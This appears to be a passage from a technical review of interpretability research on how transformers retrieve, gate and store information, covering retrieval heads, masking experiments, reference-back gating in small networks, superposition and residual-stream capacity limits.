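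Twelve heads in a long-context version of Llama-2-7B and 36 in one of Yi-6B copied at least one token of the needle in every context tested. Weaker heads were more selective. One might copy "eating a sandwich" and another "in Dolores Park".

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked this variation token by token, using random strings as needles so that the models could not have seen them in training. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads were copying at any one token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at least once. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive tokens, only about 28% were active at both. A fixed list of the 20 highest-scoring heads therefore only partly describes how the model copies a particular string.

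### Masking retrieval heads

A head can attend to the right word without affecting the answer. Wu and colleagues therefore masked retrieval heads, switching off their contribution, and compared the results with masking the same number of random non-retrieval heads. Masking the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads had a much smaller effect.

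When the researchers masked a few retrieval heads, the models left out details, for example mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more heads masked, the models invented answers, such as going to the beach. These answers were still fluent, and the remaining retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, as many heads do when no other token is relevant. Unmasked models sometimes failed too, and in some of those cases their retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong sentence.

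The effect extends to more realistic questions. Wu and colleagues tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on questions they made about recent news articles. Masking retrieval heads reduced the model's F1 score, which measures word overlap between an answer and the reference, by 9.2% and 23.1% in two settings. Masking random heads made no significant difference.

The researchers also tested the same model on general knowledge, multi-step questions and school mathematics. Masking either kind of head had little effect when the model had to answer immediately. But when it wrote out its reasoning first, masking retrieval heads clearly impaired its performance, and it overlooked important information in the question. Retrieval heads seem to help the model read what it has written, which it must do to use its reasoning as a notepad.

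For each token, Lin and colleagues ran the model once to see which heads copied, then masked those heads and ran it again. This did much more harm than masking a similar number of heads from the fixed list or at random. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking 20 heads this way reduced accuracy from 100% to zero. Other heads, including some of the highest-scoring ones, started copying in their place but could not make up for the loss. The comparison is somewhat one-sided because the per-token method selects heads that are attending to the right token at that moment.

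### Evidence from compressing the cache

If only a few heads retrieve distant facts, the others may not need the whole key-value cache. Wu and colleagues put the cache of Llama-2-7B at more than 50 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. Keeping the full cache for only 5% of the heads would reduce that to about 2.5 gigabytes, plus whatever the other heads need for nearby text. Wu and colleagues suggested this approach but did not test it.

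Later methods do use head scores to decide what to keep. Lin and colleagues report that one of them, HeadKV, which scores each head for retrieval and reasoning, performs significantly better than methods that treat all heads in a layer alike. This is consistent with a division of labour between heads, but it is weaker evidence than masking, because a compressed model can do well even if the discarded entries contained useful information that the test didn't require. Lin and colleagues also warn that a fixed selection could discard the cache of heads that rarely copy but are essential when they do. They propose predicting which heads will be needed for the next token, and found that the model's final state at one token correlates strongly with which heads copy at the next few tokens.

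### Retrieval by meaning and across tasks

The copy-paste condition requires the model to generate the same token that the head attends to. If the text mentions a sandwich and the model answers "lunch", a head that attends to "sandwich" does not score, even if it supplied the information. Zhang, Yin and colleagues argue in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) that the score therefore misses heads that retrieve by meaning.

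*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) finds that some models have separate heads for copying tokens and copying concepts. In Llama-2-7B, removing the token-copying heads did not reduce accuracy on a synonym task, though accuracy was already low. In a Pythia model, removing such heads also impaired translation, synonym and antonym tasks, so the division is not equally clear in every model.

Heads that don't copy the word can also meet the condition, because it depends only on where a head attends, not on what it passes on. In the binding lookback that Prakash and colleagues described, the model attends to the word "beer" to fetch the order code stored there. A head doing this while the model answers "beer" would count as copying the word.

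A second criticism is that heads selected on one task may not be the important ones on another. Zhang and colleagues base this on *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, in which Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to handle longer texts and compared the scores of their heads across tasks. The similarity between two question-answering tasks was 0.84 for Llama and 0.87 for Mistral, where 1 means the same pattern of scores. A third task, in which the models had to identify by number the documents that support a statement, had similarities to the other two of 0.44 and 0.59 for Llama, and 0.74 and 0.69 for Mistral.

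The similarity fell to between 0.07 and 0.28 when Zhao and colleagues scored heads in the third task for attending to the supporting passage instead of the document number. The task was the same, so part of that drop must come from the new scoring rule. Their results therefore support a limited version of the criticism, that the heads carry over well between similar tasks but less well to tasks that require a different kind of lookup.

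Zhao and colleagues also found that having the right retrieval heads does not guarantee good performance. A version of Llama trained on artificial dictionary lookups scored 0.48 on real questions, while a version trained on real data scored 0.82, even though the two shared many retrieval heads. Copying the activations of some of these shared heads from the better version to the worse one raised its score to 0.73, while copying those of random heads raised it only to 0.50. However, with a different artificial training set, random heads helped more than the shared ones. The researchers suggest that training on artificial data changes what earlier layers send to the retrieval heads, so the heads work less well on real text.

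### Query-focused retrieval heads

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different way of selecting heads, based on attention from the question rather than the answer. For a question q and the set D* of passages that contain relevant information, the score of a head is

QRscore = (1/|q|) × Σ A(t → s), summed over all tokens t in q and all tokens s in D*

A(t → s) is the attention weight from question token t to passage token s, and |q| is the number of tokens in the question, so the score is the average share of the question tokens' attention that goes to the relevant passages. If a question has four tokens and the shares are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the score is 1.0/4, or 0.25. To compute it, the researchers need to know which passages are relevant, but not the answer. The answer doesn't have to repeat any word from the text.

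The researchers averaged this score over 70 questions about long chat histories and selected the highest-scoring heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Only 8 of the top 32 were also in the top 32 by the copy-paste score. Masking the newly selected heads caused almost complete failure on the needle test, while masking the copy-paste heads did much less damage. This is surprising, because the researchers had used the needle test to choose the copy-paste heads. In Qwen-2.5-7B, masking 16 of the newly selected heads also did more damage than masking 16 copy-paste heads, but the gap was smaller with 32.

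Zhang and colleagues then used attention from the selected heads to rank passages by relevance. The table gives the share of relevant passages found in the chat histories and a standard ranking score (nDCG@10) on a collection of search tasks. Each set has 16 heads, except the set of all heads.

| Heads used | Chat histories, Llama | Search tasks, Llama | Chat histories, Qwen | Search tasks, Qwen |
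|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 19.9 |
| All | 73.2 | 42.8 | 67.1 | 22.6 |
| Copy-paste score | 81.5 | 43.4 | 70.7 | 27.4 |
| Query-focused score | 85.6 | 47.5 | 83.2 | 31.9 |

The new score used both a different rule and more natural data. To separate their effects, the researchers applied the new rule to the original needle test. The rule alone accounted for most of the improvement, except on chat histories with Llama, where the data contributed slightly more. The selection of heads was also fairly stable. With three separate samples of 128 questions, any two lists of the top 64 heads had at least 50 heads in common.

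Heads that Zhang and colleagues selected using chat histories were also good at finding the chapters needed to check claims about whole books. This result answers much of the criticism about generalization, and it is why *DySCO* (2026), which adjusts attention while a model generates text, uses these heads. It doesn't explain how the heads work, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge they don't fully understand.

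The same experiment shows that a model can find a fact without being able to use it reliably. The researchers ranked chapters with a model's own attention heads, then gave the top five back to the model and asked whether the claim was true. Llama-3.2-3B found 94.6% of the relevant chapters, nearly as many as the much larger Llama-3.1-70B (98.2%). But it judged only 24.4% of the claims correctly, compared with 74.1% for the larger model.

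### Training a model through its retrieval heads

Masking shows that a model needs certain heads, but a model can also fail because the mask disrupts later computations. A different kind of evidence would be that a model gets better at long texts when its training targets these heads. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, tested this with a method called RetMask:

1. They found the model's retrieval heads with the copy-paste score and masked them in a copy of the model.
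2. They gave the same instructions to the original model and the masked copy.
3. They trained the original model to prefer its own answers to those of the copy, using direct preference optimization, a method that makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

The experiment had to mask neither too few heads nor too many. Llama-3.1-8B has 40 retrieval heads by this threshold. With more than 60 heads masked, it scored below 10% on a mathematics test, so these heads matter for more than finding facts in long documents.

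Any training of this kind might improve a model, so Ma and Okazaki also trained versions with rejected answers from other sources. The table gives average scores on HELMET, a collection of long-text tasks, with 128,000-token inputs.

| Source of the rejected answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |
| Random heads masked, excluding retrieval heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
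| Random heads masked, from the whole model | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 45.62 |

In Llama, RetMask added 2.28 points, while masking other heads added 0.79, so about two thirds of the gain seems to come from targeting retrieval heads. The largest relative improvements were in writing with citations, from 3.09 to 5.25, and in ranking passages, from 13.73 to 18.16. The training answers averaged only about 500 tokens, so the model was not simply trained on long texts.

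The evidence from Qwen is much weaker. Masking random heads gave a slightly higher average than RetMask in the main results, though the paper's breakdown by task lists a lower average for random masking (45.37). Two versions of Olmo-3-7B also improved, by about half a point on their longest inputs. Ma and Okazaki found the largest gains in Llama, where a small group of heads does most of the copying. They suggest that in the other models, the remaining heads compensate for the masked ones, so the rejected answers are not as bad and provide a weaker training signal. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the evidence comes from four models and a single training run for each result.

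Training raised the average retrieval score of the masked heads in Llama by 0.051, compared with 0.001 for the others, so it strengthened the copying behaviour it targeted. This doesn't prove that the stronger heads caused the better results, because the training was not limited to those heads. Patching their new activations into the original model, as Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues did with the heads in their box circuit, would test this more directly.

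### Copying without maintenance or updating

When Ma and Okazaki asked their masked model to introduce a company called Chengdu Push Biotechnology, it began by describing the city of Chengdu instead. In another answer, it ignored the required format. The researchers describe these errors as losing track of what the model is supposed to maintain. But the company's name and the format were both in the instruction, which was available to the model at every step, so a failure to retrieve them from the instruction would produce the same errors.

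The key-value cache holds the needle whether or not any head attends to it. A retrieval head selects one of the stored items when the output requires it and copies its content to the current position. The needle test therefore can't show whether the model kept the item active before retrieval, and this ambiguity affects all the evidence on retrieval heads.

The test also can't show updating, because the needle never changes. If a later sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to visit a museum, a head could still get a high retrieval score for copying the old advice, as long as the model repeated it. Copying can even make changes harder to follow. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues examined how a model's predictions for one passage changed during the stage of training in which induction heads form. The model became worse at predicting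 a token that differed from the one that had followed the same word earlier in the passage.

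## Learned gating: storing, ignoring and reading out

A retrieval head selects information when the output requires it. People also have to select information when it arrives, because they can hold only a few items in memory at a time. Many models of the brain explain this selection with gates that control what enters memory and what is read out. Soni and colleagues tested whether small transformers learn something similar when a task requires them to store some symbols and ignore others.

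### Gates in models of the brain

Working memory has to take in relevant new information while protecting what it already holds from distraction. *Working memory updating for free items and for item-to-context bindings* describes gating models, in which a gate opens to let new information update memory and closes to keep irrelevant input out.

*Interactions between frontal cortex and basal ganglia in working memory* (2001) proposes that the frontal cortex keeps information active, while the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, determine when that information changes. The idea comes from the control of movement, where the basal ganglia stop inhibiting a planned action at the right time.

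Later versions of the model divide the frontal memory into clusters of neurons called stripes, which can hold different items. These versions have three main features:

- Input gating controls whether an item enters memory and which stripe it goes to.
- Output gating controls which of the stored items affects the current decision.
- Role addressability means that the network stores and finds an item by its role in the task, such as "the name that goes with this face", whatever the name is.

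A theory like this also has to explain what controls the gates without assuming a decision-maker inside the head that itself needs explaining. *Making working memory work* (2006) proposes that the network learns to control them. In the model, each stripe has "Go" neurons that open its gate and "NoGo" neurons that keep it closed. If a response turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the Go connections behind the recent gating decisions. If it turns out worse, a dip in dopamine strengthens the NoGo connections.

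### Why more storage can make memory worse

This kind of learning gets harder as the number of items grows, because the network receives one reward for a series of decisions. A wrong answer could mean that it stored the wrong item, overwrote the right one or read out the wrong stripe. Working out which decision was responsible is called the credit assignment problem.

*Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* reports simulations of this problem. The network received two to four coloured bars as input, each at a different angle. It then received one of the angles without its colour and had to output the colour. When there were more than two bars, networks with two stripes used them less and sometimes left one empty, because wrong answers had weakened useful gating decisions.

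Extra stripes did not solve the problem. With four bars and eight stripes, the network read out 2.53 stripes on average when it should have read out one, so its answers mixed several colours. Networks with two stripes read out 1.08 on average. Networks with two stripes that could merge similar colours, such as two shades of green, gave more precise answers than networks with eight, but they also guessed slightly more often.

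The limit in these simulations comes from managing memory, since there was more than enough room to store the items. The simulations show that learning alone can produce a capacity limit, but not that it causes most of the limit in people. The explanation predicts that a transformer with access to its whole input should still have difficulty when it has more items to manage, and Soni and colleagues set out to test this.

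### The reference-back task

The N-back task is a poor test of gating because every response combines storing, comparing, updating and removing items. Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank (2021), in *Analogous computations in working memory input, output and motor gating*, used a task that separates some of these operations. Participants saw letters and other symbols one at a time and had to remember the current reference item in each category. For every new item, they said whether it matched the reference in its category. A red frame meant the new item then became the reference, and a blue frame meant the old reference stayed.

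Suppose the references are O and %, and an X appears in a red frame. The participant answers "different", replaces O with X and keeps %. Input gating selects what to replace, and output gating selects O for the comparison.

Participants responded more slowly when the frame colour, the category or the response changed from one trial to the next. When two of these changed together, the delay was usually shorter than the sum of their separate delays, so the operations seem to overlap in time. The delays are compatible with separate gates, but Rac-Lubashevsky and Frank note that other researchers explain similar delays by the need to move attention from one remembered item to another.

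Soni and colleagues turned this task into text. Two registers, Reg0 and Reg1, replace the two categories, and the words "Store" and "Ignore" replace the coloured frames. At each step, the model outputs whether the new symbol matches the one in the named register, and then the instruction takes effect. In the example below, from the 2024 version of the study, Reg0 starts with Sym4 and Reg1 with Sym3.

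| Step | Input | Compare with | Answer | Reg0 afterwards | Reg1 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Store Reg0 Sym5 | Sym4 | Different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 2 | Store Reg1 Sym3 | Sym3 | Same | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 3 | Ignore Reg1 Sym4 | Sym3 | Different | Sym5 | Sym3 |
| 4 | Ignore Reg0 Sym5 | Sym5 | Same | Sym5 | Sym3 |

If a fifth step paired Reg1 with Sym4, the answer would be "different", because the model should have ignored Sym4 in step 3. A model that answers "same" whenever the register and symbol have appeared together before would get this wrong, because step 3 pairs Reg1 with Sym4. The answer would also be "different" for Reg0 with Sym4, because Sym5 replaced Sym4 in step 1.

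Shortcuts can still produce fairly good scores. Always answering "different" is right about 66% of the time. Answering "same" whenever the text contains an instruction to store that symbol in that register, even if another symbol has since replaced it, is right 80% of the time. A network therefore has to score well above 80% before its accuracy suggests that it is doing more than using this shortcut.

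### Keys as input gates and queries as output gates

The transformers in the study had two layers with two attention heads each, and no feed-forward blocks. Soni and colleagues trained them from scratch on 100,000 sequences, each with ten answers to predict. For the detailed analysis, they chose a network that answered every test question correctly.

This network's first layer gathered each step's instruction, register and symbol at the symbol's position. The heads in the second layer searched for the step that last stored something in the relevant register. Steps with a Store instruction received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, and steps with an Ignore instruction received 0.4%.

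The researchers then used path patching to replace only the keys or only the queries in the second layer with those from a sequence in which they had changed one word.

| Word changed | Vectors replaced | Effect on attention |
|---|---|---|
| Store becomes Ignore for the symbol in the register | Keys | Moves away from this symbol |
| The register named when the model last stored a symbol | Keys | Moves to the symbol stored there before |
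| The register named at an older step that no longer matters | Keys | None |
| The register in the current question | Queries | Moves to the symbol in the other register |

Attention and answers changed as predicted in every case. The keys therefore worked like an input gate that also assigns an address, since they determined which symbols the network could find later and under which register. The queries determined which register the network read, like an output gate. Changing the queries never made the network attend to an ignored symbol.

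Changing the current symbol in the query also had no effect on attention. The network looked up the register first and then compared the contents, rather than searching for earlier copies of that symbol. The brain models require this ability to address memory by role.

### When gating fails to emerge

These results might follow automatically from the way attention works, so Soni and colleagues trained the same kind of network on two easier tasks. In one, each register had its own symbols and a third set was always to be ignored, so the network could learn a fixed role for each symbol. In the other, each register still had its own symbols, but any of them could come with an Ignore instruction.

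The first task produced neither form of gating. The second produced only input gating, as the researchers had predicted, because the network had to attend to the instructions but could identify the register from the symbol alone.

They also tested generalization to register-symbol pairings that were missing from the training data. For the full task, they never showed certain symbols with one of the registers during training.

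| Training task | Input gating | Output gating | Accuracy, familiar pairings | Accuracy, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full task, 5% of symbols held out | Yes | Yes | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Full task, 60% of symbols held out | Yes | Yes | 99.3% | 95.3% |
| Separate registers, shared Ignore symbols | Yes | No | 94.6% | 77.2% |
| Separate registers, separate Ignore symbols | No | No | 80.8% | 88.6% |

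The networks with both gates generalized best, but this doesn't prove the gates were the reason. In the two easier tasks, no symbol appeared in both registers, so nothing in the data favored treating registers and symbols as independent. This could explain both the missing gates and the poor generalization. The researchers held out 60% of the symbols partly to make the comparison fairer. This left 35 symbols per register, but the control with shared Ignore symbols had only 25 per register.

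The results for the two controls are also unexpected. The network with input gating did worse on new pairings than the one without gating, which did better on new pairings than on familiar ones. Soni and colleagues suggest that the ungated network had memorized the training data in a way that failed when the test mixed in unfamiliar pairings, but they leave the details to future work.

A cleaner comparison would use networks trained on the same data that differ only in whether they developed gates. The researchers have such networks, because they also trained 20 on the full task from different random starting points. Five reached 100% accuracy, and the other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, averaging 97.72%.

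The researchers measured gating in these networks by how often a patch to the keys or queries changed the answer as predicted. Three of the five perfect networks reached 100% on both patching tests less than halfway through training. Many of the other networks failed the tests, with scores as low as 49%. A sudden drop in a network's errors during training often coincided with a sudden rise in its patching scores, which the researchers interpret as the moment it learned to gate.

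Gating is therefore associated with perfect performance, but a network can get at least 94% right without passing the tests for gating. That accuracy is far above what the best shortcut the researchers tried achieves, so these networks must do something more sophisticated, though it is not known what. The perfect patching results in the previous table come from one successful network, and not every transformer trained on this task learns the same mechanism.

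### A third register

Accuracy fell from an average of about 98.3% across the 20 networks with two registers to 95.4% with three, and doubling the training time made little difference. The drop is small, but it occurred although the sequences fit easily into the context, so the network could attend to every earlier step.

Networks that had first learned the task with two registers got above 95% within the first few passes through the new training data and ended with the highest scores on the output gating test. Earlier training on the control task with separate symbols helped much less. Each condition used 22 random starting points.

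Soni and colleagues attribute the difficulty to credit assignment, as in the brain models. In support of this, a network of the same size learned the harder task much faster once earlier training had given it a useful strategy. But the comparison covers only one additional register. It also doesn't show that the fall comes from the same learning problem as in the stripe networks, which learn from rewards and have to choose where to put each item.

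### Gates or ordinary attention

A sceptic could say that "input gate" and "output gate" are just new names for keys and queries. Every attention head multiplies keys and queries together, so neither has any effect alone. Any head that solves this task also has to avoid ignored symbols and find the right register.

Soni and colleagues reply that the brain models have the same dependence, because an item must enter memory before it can be read out. Storing and reading out are both necessary, but they are distinct if changing one has a different effect from changing the other, as it did in the patching experiments.

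This reply is only partly convincing, because the design of the task explains some of the separation. The instruction for an old symbol is next to that symbol, where the head computes a key, and the register in question is at the current step, where the head computes the query. If the network solves the task by looking up registers, this layout largely determines which vector carries which information. But the head could still have attended to ignored symbols, with value vectors that contributed nothing, so the finding that the keys exclude them is informative.

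The control tasks provide a better answer to the sceptic. The networks with separate symbols also used attention and learned their task perfectly, yet they failed the gating tests. "Gating" is therefore more specific than "attention learned the task", because it distinguishes one way of learning from another.

The comparison with the brain models is weaker for storage. In those models, a closed input gate prevents an item from staying in memory, and a new item replaces the old one in its stripe. The transformer keeps every item, and its input gate only controls whether later steps can find it. When the researchers changed the register in the keys of the latest symbol, the network went back to the symbol that had been there before, which a stripe would already have lost.

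All of this evidence comes from tiny networks trained on a single task. Soni and colleagues say it remains open whether N-back or other working-memory tasks would produce the same mechanism, and they have not tested entirely new symbols. In the 2024 version, they also mention a similar task with one register, two symbols and long sequences, on which comparable transformers did well in training but struggled with data unlike the training data.

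### Signs of gating in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, which seldom includes explicit instructions about what to store. The "remove tag" that Tang and colleagues found in the boxes task may be a counterpart to an Ignore instruction, but it is not properly tied to a particular box, so it can suppress an object even in boxes that still contain it. In the small transformers, by contrast, an Ignore instruction for Reg1 leaves the contents of Reg0 available.

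In the N-back task, an output gate that selects by role should direct attention to the letter N places back, whatever that letter is. Gong measured whether the five most important heads in each model gave this position at least as much attention as its neighbours. The heads did so on 88% to 91% of trials when the current letter matched the one N back and the model answered correctly, but on only about 25% when the letters didn't match and the model correctly said so. Gong concludes that these heads attend to earlier copies of the current letter. The small transformers, by contrast, looked up the register regardless of the symbol.

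*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found a clearer separation of roles in a different task. The researchers altered a model's activations at one position in the text and tested whether it reported the position. "Gate heads" affected whether the model reported any position, and "router heads" affected which one it reported. With normal gate-head outputs, all three models answered "none" much more often, even when the router-head outputs came from a run with the alteration. Pretrained models can therefore have separate components for whether to report something and what to report. The experiment did not involve storing, replacing or ignoring items, so it is only an analogy to working memory.

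*Unable to Forget* (2025) takes a more negative view and infers from falling accuracy that current models lack true top-down control of memory. It describes attention as a partial filter that works when there is little interference but that a model can't strengthen on demand. The falling accuracy shows that selection fails under heavy interference, but this doesn't rule out a gate, because the stripe networks had gates and also failed when they had too many items to manage.

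Engineers can also build gates into a model. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) tested gates at several positions in models with up to 15 billion parameters. A gate that scales the output of attention depending on the current token improved performance and stopped the first tokens of a text from attracting a disproportionate share of attention. Such a gate gives the model another way to reduce what a head passes on, but the model would still have to learn which items to store and which to ignore.

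## Capacity limits of the residual stream and of binding

Choosing what to store and what to ignore only matters if a system can't hold or use everything. In a transformer, "capacity" can refer to three different quantities:

- The key-value cache grows with the text.
- The residual stream vector at one position has a fixed width. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give widths from 2,048 numbers in the one-billion-parameter Llama model to 16,384 in the largest one. At 16 bits per number, the narrower vector could in theory hold 32,768 bits.
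- A single decision, such as the choice of the next token, can use only what reaches the last position.

If one of these quantities is large, the others may still be small. The width of the residual stream is the most obvious possible bottleneck between the cache and the answer.

### Superposition and readout noise

A space with d dimensions can have at most d directions that are all perpendicular to each other. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a residual stream with 512 dimensions could represent at most 512 features. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

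*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a tiny network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active at the same time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored more than two in overlapping directions, so reading one feature also picked up a little of the others.

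A simple calculation shows how large this price is. Suppose a model stores m items by adding m random vectors of length 1 into a single vector s. To read item j, it takes the dot product of s with that item's vector:

vⱼ·s = 1 + Σ vⱼ·vᵢ, summed over all i ≠ j

The 1 is the signal and the sum is noise from the other items. The size of the noise follows in four steps:

1. Turn the axes so that vⱼ points along the first one. The dot product vⱼ·vᵢ is then just the first entry of vᵢ.
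2. The squares of the d entries of vᵢ add up to 1. In a random direction no entry is special, so each square is 1/d on average.
3. Each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero and its variance is 1/d.
4. The noise has m − 1 independent terms, and their variances add up to (m − 1)/d.

The standard deviation of the noise is the square root of this, which is roughly √(m/d) unless m is very small.

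| Items stored | d = 64 | d = 512 | d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

With 24 items, a reader that compares 25 candidates and picks the one with the highest score would be wrong about 1% of the time in 512 dimensions and almost never in 4,096.

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, found that this kind of memory can store about half a bit per neuron. At that rate, 512 neurons could hold about 256 bits. Recording one of 25 possible values for each of 24 names takes only about 111 bits.

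### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes random, independent directions, items of equal strength, a linear readout and a vector that contains nothing else. A trained network can do better. It could place 24 items at right angles in 512 dimensions and have no noise, or use a nonlinear step to filter out small amounts of noise.

It can also do worse, because it may not spread the items over the whole width. Binding tags, for example, seem to occupy only a few directions. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that a single attention head often works with just 64 or 128 dimensions. The relevant d may therefore be far below the width of the residual stream. With 64 dimensions, the noise for 24 items is more than half as large as the signal.

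Each name and country has its own position in the cache, so a transformer doesn't have to add all the items into one vector. A head that attends to the right position retrieves mostly the item stored there. The estimate applies when a model gathers several items at one position, or when a head spreads its attention over many of them. A failure to recall one pair out of 24 is therefore not evidence that 24 items were too many for one vector.

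### Clearing used information

The residual stream also carries much more than the items in a memory task. Each layer only adds to it, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage et al. (2021) therefore compared the stream's dimensions to memory or bandwidth and expected them to be in high demand. A feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their results, and the later layers have just as many neurons.

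The researchers saw hints that some components free space by reading information from the residual stream and writing its negative back. For instance, some neurons have output weights that point largely opposite to their input weights. They cautioned that such a component might delete information only in certain cases, as part of a particular computation.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found clearer evidence in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. To measure how much of a component's output b is still present in the stream's current value a, they used the projection ratio:

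PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

A ratio of 1 means all of the output is present, and 0 means none is. For one attention head in the first layer, the ratio was close to 1 after the head wrote its output and stayed there through the second layer. It fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads wrote theirs. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they cancelled about 91% of the early head's output.

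Janiak and colleagues tested whether these six heads were responding to the early head by removing the early head's output from the input to the six heads' value vectors. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the later heads reading the early head's output.

This erasure can mislead researchers who look at one component at a time. Under direct logit attribution, which converts a component's output directly into scores for the next token, the early head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top" at the end of a sentence about a cupboard. But it seemed to do so just as strongly on unrelated text, so it could not have been using the sentence. Across many texts, the later heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution.

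The experiment, on one head in one small model, shows that a model can remove information it wrote earlier. Janiak and colleagues did not test whether later components use the freed space or whether the model would do worse without the erasure, so their measurements don't show that the erasure serves a purpose, as the term "memory management" implies.

In an informal experiment, toy transformers were trained on sequences that depended for a while on the result of a random event, such as a coin toss, which later became useless for prediction. The networks still kept the result in their residual streams, although erasing it then did not affect their predictions. Narrowing the stream alone did not make them drop it, perhaps because attention could work it out again from the text. The networks lost some results only when several outdated ones competed for space in a narrow stream, and they lost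 the oldest first.

Width can therefore affect what a network keeps. But the lost information was useless by design, so losing it caused no wrong answers. The networks also lost information according to its age, whereas a good memory system would discard the least useful information.

### How much text fits into one vector

The width of the residual stream would plausibly explain small capacity limits if one vector could carry only a few items. Kuratov and colleagues tested how much a language model can extract from a single vector. For each text, they placed a separate vector in front, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted only that vector until the model could reproduce the text. They counted a text length as successful if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct preceding tokens.

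The table shows the longest successful text for book passages and for random words. The last two columns give the average information the vector supplied, measured as the reduction in the model's uncertainty about the text.

| Model | Books, tokens | Random words, tokens | Books, bits | Random words, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-410M | 96 | 72 | 431 | 630 |
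| Pythia-1.4B | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce twice as many tokens from books as from random words, but the vector supplied a similar amount of information in both cases. The model can predict many words of a book by itself, so the vector supplies less for each one. Stories published after the models' release gave almost the same results as older books, so the models were not just reproducing texts from their training data.

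The theoretical maximum for a vector with d numbers of b bits each and a vocabulary of V tokens is

L ≤ d × b / log₂V

For Llama-3.2-1B, the maximum is 2,048 × 16 / 17, or about 1,930 tokens. The vector raised the number of correct tokens by 426 on average, about 22% of that maximum.

Width does not explain why models differ in capacity. Models with about one billion parameters have roughly the same theoretical maximum, yet the longest text they handled successfully ranged from 128 to 512 tokens. Pythia-2.8B reached only 128 tokens, fewer than the smaller Pythia-1.4B. Newer models generally did better than older ones, and Kuratov and colleagues think the quality of training is partly responsible. They leave open exactly which properties of a model determine its capacity.

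A model would not normally produce these vectors. The researchers found them by a long search for each text, while earlier methods that train a model to compress text without loss fit only about ten tokens into each vector. The result also tells us more about storage than about use. The vector enters at the first layer, and the model can attend to the resulting keys and values again for every token it predicts. Each prediction needs only a small part of the content, so the model never has to use all 1,568 tokens in one prediction.

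### How much one attention head can combine

Some tasks require several items at once, such as averaging several numbers in a text. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, proved limits for this kind of task. In their version, every position holds some data and a list of q other positions, and the network must output the average of the data at those positions.

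They found that the number of dimensions m that an attention head needs in its queries and keys grows roughly in proportion to q, the number of items the head combines. The length of the text, which determines how many items the head chooses from, hardly matters, since m needs to grow only with the logarithm of that length in the construction they give.

The proof turns the head into a message between two people. Alice and Bob each have some of q possible objects and want to know whether they have any in common. Mathematicians had already proved that they must exchange at least q bits to be certain. An attention head would let them do it as follows:

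1. For each object, Bob writes +1 in one position if he has it and −1 if he does not. He also writes −1 in a second position as a blank.
2. Alice makes a list of positions. For each object she has, she lists Bob's answer, and for each object she lacks, she lists the blank.
3. The average over her list is exactly −1 if they have nothing in common, and higher otherwise.
4. Bob can compute the attention head's output himself if Alice sends him her query, which consists of m numbers with p bits each.

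The query must therefore contain at least about q bits, so m × p can't be much smaller than q. Otherwise, Alice and Bob could solve their problem with fewer bits than the minimum.

This does limit how much information can be used in one decision, but the limit is far too high to explain why models lose track of a few pairs. Sanford and colleagues give m as 128 for the largest GPT-3 model, so at 16 bits per number, a query has 2,048 bits. Unless a constant that the proof leaves unspecified is far from one, the limit starts to matter only when a head has to combine hundreds or thousands of arbitrary items, whereas naming Bob's country requires only one.

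The researchers also compared tasks that relate two items with tasks that relate three. A single head with m = 3 can check, for each number in a list, whether it and another number add up to zero (on a scale that wraps around, like a clock). Checking whether each number and two others add up to zero requires more heads, dimensions or precision in a single attention layer, and the total has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the list. The task is easier if the three numbers are close together or if two of them are always neighbours, which may be why language models seldom have this problem with ordinary sentences.

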